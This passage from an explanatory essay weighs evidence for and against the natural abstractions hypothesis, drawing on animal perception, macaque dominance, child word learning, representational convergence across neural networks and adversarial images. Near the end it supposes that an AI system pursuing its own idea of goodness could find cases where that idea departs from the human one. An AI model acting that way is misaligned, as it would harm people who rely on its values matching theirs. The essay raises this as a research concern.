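Other comparisons show only partial similarity. *Natural Abstractions* cites work that found that fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond most strongly to lines at particular angles. These neurons form a pinwheel pattern across the surface of the brain in only some mammals. This variation matters little if agents' concepts need only be translatable, since different arrangements of cells can store the same information.

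A hunter and its prey can also track different coarse variables during the same chase. The mouse responds to the size and growth of an outline. A hawk, according to Hein and colleagues, turns in proportion to the rotation of its line of sight to the prey:

rate of turning = N × rate at which the line of sight rotates.

Here N is a constant. If N were 3 and the line of sight were rotating at 5 degrees per second, the hawk would turn at 15 degrees per second. This simple rule accounts for flight paths that look tortuous. The hawk doesn't need to track the mouse's whiskers to follow it, but the angle it tracks is different from the outline that the mouse tracks. The hawk and the mouse are therefore better evidence for the claim that agents discard fine detail than for premise 4.

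Animals with the same information may also act on it differently. Yilmaz and Meister's mice at Harvard always ran, while their mice at Caltech sometimes froze, perhaps because of how they were housed. In *Economic and social modulations of innate decision-making in mice*, mice had to pass under an expanding disc to reach a reward. They entered the arena more often than when they had explored it without the disc, but made shorter visits. Behaviour is therefore an imperfect guide to whether two animals share an abstraction.

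### Power among macaques

Some animals track things that change much more slowly than a threat from overhead, which lasts less than a second. *Coarse-graining as a downward causation mechanism* (Flack, 2017) describes an example in macaques. Macaques fight often, and the result of any one fight depends partly on passing circumstances. After a monkey learns from a series of fights that it will probably lose to another, it starts signalling subordination to that monkey in peaceful moments. A monkey's *power* is the extent to which the group agrees that it can win fights. Each monkey seems to estimate its own power from how many of these signals it receives and from whom.

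A summary of a series of fights can predict better than the latest fight alone. Suppose one monkey beats another 70 per cent of the time. Someone who took the winner of a single fight to be the stronger monkey would be right 70 per cent of the time, but picking whichever monkey won most of 21 fights would be right about 97 per cent of the time. Flack adds that a monkey may be able to forget the individual fights once it has started to signal, which would save memory, though she says nobody yet knows exactly how this works.

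Flack argues that animals can adjust their behaviour to an aggregate quantity only if it changes slowly compared with the events that produce it and the time needed to estimate it. Power meets this condition because the group may have many fights in an hour, while the ranking lasts much longer. The movement of the cat's body was worth tracking in the toy model for the same reason.

Her account gives less support to convergence. She expects individuals to agree about power when they have seen similar numbers of fights, learn from one another, have similar mental capacity and have a good reason to be accurate. She thinks members of such a system rarely all perceive its aggregate properties the same way. The macaques' agreement could therefore come from shared experience and similar brains. The macaques also create the variable themselves, because their signals make the ranking stable enough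 to be worth tracking.

### Learning a word from three examples

People often learn a concept that others use from only one or a few examples. Jenner, Lang and Chan treat this as evidence for natural abstractions, at least among humans, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a picture book contains 20 animals. A new word could in principle refer to any combination of them, which gives about a million possible meanings. If a parent points to three of the animals and calls each one a "dog", 131,072 combinations still include all three.

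If a child considered all these meanings equally likely, they would have to ask about each of the other 17 animals. To understand after three examples, the child must have regarded nearly all the other meanings as implausible from the start. The parent must have much the same expectations, or the child's guess wouldn't match what the parent meant.

These shared expectations might come from the world. If dogs resemble one another in many ways that are useful for prediction, the child may have grouped them before hearing the word, and only needs to learn the group's name. But the parent and child also have similar brains, senses and bodies, and live in the same culture. Any of these could make the same meanings seem plausible to both, so fast learning among people doesn't show that a very different mind would find "dog" an obvious category.

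Jenner, Lang and Chan accept that similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about all minds, and say that psychology may be more useful for finding counterexamples. A concept that differs between human cultures is unlikely to be one that every mind would reach. One defender of the hypothesis replies that people who have never encountered snow probably have no concept of it, but would recognise it as a distinct thing soon after moving somewhere snowy. This example distinguishes lacking the experience needed to form a concept from lacking the ability to form it, though it still involves only people.

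Machines are less similar to people than animals are. *Natural Abstractions* mentions that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, developed concepts that human players use. It didn't learn them from records of human games, so shared data is a weaker explanation for the overlap. But the program and the players shared the rules of chess, and a search for human concepts inside a program will miss any concepts that people lack.

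### Whether neural networks are converging

A neural network represents a picture or a sentence as a long list of numbers, each showing how active one artificial neuron is. Researchers can't compare the lists from two networks directly, because the neurons in one don't correspond to those in the other. They check whether both networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. For example, both may place "cat" close to "dog" and far from "jellyfish".

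One way to compare how two networks represent pictures is to take 1,000 pictures, find each picture's ten nearest neighbours in each network, and count how many neighbours the networks share. Unrelated networks would share about 1 per cent by chance, and identical ones would share all of them. A score of 15 per cent would be well above chance, but most neighbours would still differ. So a finding that networks are becoming more similar doesn't mean they are nearly the same.

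In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola, then all at MIT, proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, that different AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world behind their data. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes Huh's main test. He gave pictures from Wikipedia to five vision models and their captions to eleven language models, then compared how the two kinds of model arranged them. The arrangements became steadily more similar as the models became more powerful.

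The result is interesting because the two kinds of model learned from different types of data, pictures and text. If they had all learned from the same pictures, the stronger ones might just have picked up the same quirks of that collection. But the two types of data are not fully independent, because human concepts shape both what people photograph and what they write about.

Alexei Efros, who has advised three of the four researchers, thinks they are wrong. He points out that Wikipedia's pictures and captions contain very similar information by design, while much of what people see is hard to put into words. Christopher Wolfram, who has studied similarity between language models, warns that a result from one dataset may not hold for a more unusual one. The similarity score also depends on which layers are compared and which measure is used. Isola agrees that the question is unsettled, but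 finds the cases where models are similar more informative than those where they may differ.

Quanta Magazine reports that in 2025 researchers devised a method for converting one language model's internal representations of sentences into another's. This supports the idea that networks' concepts are translatable more strongly than a similarity score does, because it shows that the conversion can be done in practice. However, both models learned from human language.

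*Natural Abstractions* cites several results that count against strong convergence. McCoy, Min and Linzen found in 2019 that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently to new tasks. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained small networks on problems in group theory. The networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same design and saw the data in the same order. Shared design and data therefore don't guarantee shared abstractions, and having the same thing to predict apparently doesn't either.

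### Models of molecules

Models that predict the behaviour of atoms are a cleaner test than models of pictures and words, because physics determines the right answers and human language has less influence. Researchers at MIT compared nearly sixty scientific models, including some that worked with proteins and others that took in molecules as strings of text, graphs or atoms in three-dimensional space. The models' internal representations of small molecules were very similar, even when the models had learned from different datasets. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as they became more accurate.

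Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports a similar result for seven leading models of atomic forces. Researchers described each arrangement of atoms by how it relates to a fixed set of reference arrangements, which let them place all seven models in one shared space. Despite their different designs and training data, the models organised the arrangements in much the same way and preserved patterns from the periodic table. The researchers could also join part of one model's representation to part of another's.

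In the MIT study, however, nearly all the models produced representations that contained little information when given structures very unlike those in their training data. These poor representations also resembled one another, so a high similarity score can mean that the models have failed in the same way. The researchers concluded that models don't yet encode truly universal structure.

These studies are better evidence that models converge than that predicting distant things favours high-level summaries. The force on an atom depends mostly on the exact positions of nearby atoms, so a model of atomic forces predicts something nearby and needs fine detail. These models still converged, so distance can't be the reason. Whatever made them converge may also explain some of the convergence between models of pictures and text.

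Huh and his colleagues have their own explanations, which *Are AI Models Escaping Plato's Cave* lists as task generality, model capacity and a bias towards simplicity. Fewer representations are suitable for a network that has to do many tasks than for one that does a single task. A larger network is more likely to be able to hold the best representation. Training also tends to find simple solutions, and Discover Magazine's *AI Systems Are Converging on the Human Perception of Reality* explains that this should leave bigger models with fewer possible solutions.

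None of these explanations requires the tasks to involve distant things. They are compatible with Wentworth's argument, since distance could be one reason a simple representation serves many tasks. But we can't distinguish his explanation from these using a study that finds only that larger models are more alike.

### Sharks, dolphins and pictures of apples

In May 2026 an alignment researcher proposed a *convergent abstraction hypothesis* as a less ambitious alternative to Wentworth's. It holds that agents form similar abstractions when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies. Both needed to swim fast without wasting energy, and certain shapes move through water more efficiently. But their shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water without one, look quite different.

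On this view, the concepts two minds share depend on what their circumstances have in common. Any mind in this universe encounters objects that persist and events that cause other events. Minds that live at the human scale, of about a metre, a second and a kilogram, may also share concepts such as liquids, containers and tools. Minds that learn from human writing may also share the concepts of money and promises. The researcher expects visiting aliens to know arithmetic, but to have a concept like "chair" only if they studied life on Earth.

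The main evidence comes from *adversarial images*, pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier. An ordinary image classifier agrees with people about most photographs of apples, but a change that a person would barely notice can make it label an apple a toaster with high confidence. The network's concept of an apple therefore differs from the human one in ways that ordinary photographs rarely reveal.

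Fort and a colleague reduced the mismatch by giving a classifier several copies of each image, from sharp to coarse, and requiring consistent answers across them. Fooling this classifier took changes that make sense to people. For example, attacks turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and leaving the white areas as snow, and an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and adding spikes. Fort concludes that networks that learn from internet images converge on human-like visual concepts, but only if their design makes them consistent across scales.

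This evidence gives Wentworth some support. A label that stays the same when an image loses its fine detail must depend on coarse information, and requiring such labels brought the network closer to people. But engineers imposed this requirement. The argument about distance depends on the environment imposing a similar one on any agent that predicts far ahead, which the experiment didn't test.

A reader objected that the two hypotheses describe the same phenomenon, because wings wouldn't evolve repeatedly if physical laws didn't limit the ways to fly. That is true of wings, but physical laws can leave several good solutions open, as the squid shows. Under the convergent hypothesis, a mind's history and design can determine which solution it uses. The hypothesis's proposer accepts that natural latents identify one important source of convergence, and doubts only that they determine which abstractions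 a particular learner will use.

The difference matters to the researcher because it could also arise with moral concepts. An AI system's idea of goodness might match the human idea in nearly every ordinary case, as the classifier's idea of an apple does. But if the two match only under a narrow set of conditions, a system that pursues its own version hard enough could find cases where they differ.

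### Changing only the distance

The mouse studies varied what the animals saw, and the neural network studies compared models of different sizes, designs and training data. None of them changed how far ahead one kind of agent had to predict and measured how coarse its representation became. The literature on natural abstractions seems to contain no such experiment on animals or on networks that learn from everyday scenes.

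The closest evidence comes from Koch-Janusz and Ringel's work on the dimer model. An algorithm that searched for information about a block's distant surroundings left out local detail, while a network trained to reproduce the block itself captured that detail. The argument implies this difference, but the work used a regular grid and compared only two targets, with a different method for each.

Image classifiers provide a hint from a more natural setting. Those trained on a standard collection of photographs rely heavily on texture, such as the pattern of an animal's fur, whereas people rely more on shape. These classifiers are trained to label each photograph, so they never have to predict where the animal will go. Someone discussing Wentworth's hypothesis suggested that networks trained on video should rely more on shape, because an animal that took the time to examine a leaping tiger's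 fur would be unlikely to survive. Comparing the two kinds of network would require accounting for their design, since the usual design of image classifiers also favours repeated patterns, whatever the network has to predict.

An experimenter could test the argument directly by training three networks of the same design, with the same limited memory, on the same videos of a cat. One would predict the scene a twentieth of a second ahead, another half a second ahead and the third five seconds ahead. She would then measure how accurately she could use each network's memory to recover the movement of the fur, the position of the body and the cat's general habits. If the argument is right, information about the fur's movement should disappear from memory first as the prediction time increases, followed by the body's exact position. If every network kept the same mixture of detail, prediction distance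 would not explain why their summaries are coarse, even if the networks' representations were nearly identical.
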